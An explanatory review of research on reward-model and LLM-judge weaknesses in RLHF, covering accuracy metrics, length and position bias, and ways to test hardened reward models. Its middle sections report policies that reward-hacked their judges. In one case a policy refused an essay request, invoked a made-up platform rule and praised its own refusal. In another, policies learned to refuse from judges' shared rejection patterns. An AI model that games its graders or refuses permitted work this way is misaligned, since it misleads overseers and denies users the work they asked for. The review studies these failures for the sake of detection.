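*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* paired 13 reward models with four policies. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the rise in gold reward stayed below 0.4, and was sometimes negative. One reason is that accuracy counts every misranking equally. Suppose a reward model gives the policy's responses to a prompt an average score of 1.0, but scores a good response 0.3 and a bad one 0.6. Training tends to make responses that score below the average less likely, so this misranking does little to promote the bad response. The researchers devised a harm-aware accuracy that doesn't penalize a misranking if all the bad responses score below the policy's average. It usually predicted the rise in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, though still weakly.

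Attack success rates have a similar fault. An attack that raises a bad response's score from 0.1 to 0.6 counts as a success if the good response scores 0.3, but training would not push a policy that already averages 1.0 toward that bad response. Counting only attacks that also score above the policy's average, as Adv-RM's threshold already does, would make the measure more relevant to training.

In Malik and colleagues' experiments, a gap of nearly 19 points on RewardBench 2 made little difference to the policies, so a hardened reward model's gain of a point or less is unlikely to explain a better policy. But a benchmark that predicts policy quality so poorly can't rule out a real gain in accuracy on the policy's own responses. Malik and colleagues also reported the best checkpoint from each run. Two reward models can take a policy to the same peak and differ greatly in how soon it declines,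 so these results provide little evidence about reward hacking itself.

### When the judge has the same weakness

People often prefer longer answers, and reward models learn this preference, which is why researchers now control for length, according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025). Language-model judges have the same bias. According to *PromptOps* (2026), they can also favor a response because of its position in the prompt or because it came from their own model family, and choosing a more capable judge doesn't eliminate these biases. Showing each pair in both orders addresses position bias but not biases about length or style.

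Random errors mostly cancel out over many comparisons, but a consistent bias does not, and a policy can learn to exploit it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) gives an example from code review, in which a program kept allocating memory without releasing it and would eventually crash under load. The judge praised the clean naming and gave the program 4 out of 5, while a human reviewer gave it 2. A policy rewarded by such a judge would learn to write tidy code, and a second judge with the same bias would score this as an improvement.

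Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold judge and trained smaller judges on its scores. Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned in writing first. The researchers then used each kind of judge to train policies.

With the non-reasoning judges, the gold score rose and then fell, which is the usual pattern of overoptimization. Larger judges delayed the fall, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it. With the reasoning judges, the gold score kept climbing, and much faster after roughly 700 to 1,000 steps. On a plot of gold reward, the reasoning judges therefore look impossible to hack.

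The responses, however, showed that a Llama policy with 8 billion parameters had learned to mislead the judge. When asked for a 350-word essay on habits, it refused, cited a made-up platform rule against essays, and added a note praising its refusal. The researchers read 100 of its responses and found the same strategy throughout. The gold judge failed to catch it even after they rewrote the judge's instructions to target it. The strategy also fooled GPT-4.1, which had played no part in training and preferred this policy to Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on the creative writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark.

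A judge's agreement with the gold judge on ordinary responses didn't predict whether its policy's gold score would rise or fall. One judge that didn't reason scored 89.7 out of 100 for agreement and a reasoning judge scored 89.3, yet the gold score fell for the first judge's policy and rose for the second's. The reasoning judges had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning. When Liu and colleagues left that step out, the gold score fell as it had with the other judges. A likely explanation is that copying the gold judge's reasoning also copied its blind spots, so an exploit that worked on the smaller reasoning judge also worked on the gold judge.

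Hardening a reward model on a gold model's labels could have the same effect. The reward model might copy the gold model more closely, and the policy would then find outputs that both models overrate. This is a risk in Bukharin and colleagues' synthetic runs.

Adding judges from other families is only a partial safeguard. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhou in which policies trained on a judge's verdicts about school mathematics problems. The judge passed more and more answers while the share of correct answers stayed flat, and judges from other families made the same mistakes. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) examined the opposite error, wrongly rejecting good answers. When judges shared a pattern of wrong rejections, the policy learned it and began to refuse, and using a jury of several judges didn't remove the pattern.

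The most direct test is to have people rate a sample of responses without knowing which reward model was used to train the policy that wrote them. The sample should come from late in training, since Liu and colleagues' policies learned their most effective exploit only after hundreds of steps. The sample can be small if the exploit is as crude as a fake refusal, but catching subtle factual errors would take experts and more time. Where people can't judge reliably, tasks with checkable answers are a better test.

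### What each measure can show

Studies of hardened reward models have used different measures of success, and each is open to different rival explanations.

| Measure | What it can show | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | When quality peaks and how far it then falls | Exploits that also fool the gold model |
| Steps before decline | How long training can run at these settings | A reward model that only slows the policy |
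| KL per token | How far the policy has moved from its start | Harmless changes of style, or longer responses |
| Judge win rate | Which of two policies a judge prefers on open-ended prompts | Tastes that the judge and reward model share |
| Task accuracy | Whether answers are correct | Padding, flattery and other faults that leave the answer correct |

The number of training steps before performance declines is a practical measure, but slower learning can also increase it. If slower learning explains the whole gain, a developer could get the same benefit by lowering the learning rate or stopping earlier, without hardening the reward model. A judge win rate has to be measured at several checkpoints to show whether either policy has passed its peak.

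Task accuracy is the hardest of these measures to game, and it revealed the judge's errors in Zhou's experiment. But it covers only part of what RLHF is for. For example, a policy that added paragraphs of praise for the user to every correct answer would not score lower on a mathematics test.

One experiment could test all the rival explanations together by training policies on four reward models: an ordinary one, a flattened copy of it, one with extra data that isn't adversarial, and a hardened one. Each would need several runs, with gold reward plotted against KL divergence and people rating samples at matched points. If the hardened model's curve stayed above the other three and the human ratings agreed, robustness would be the best remaining explanation. Tamber and colleagues needed 36 hours for a run with an 8-billion-parameter policy. At that rate, three runs on each reward model would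 take 18 days on a single machine with four graphics cards, not counting the human ratings.
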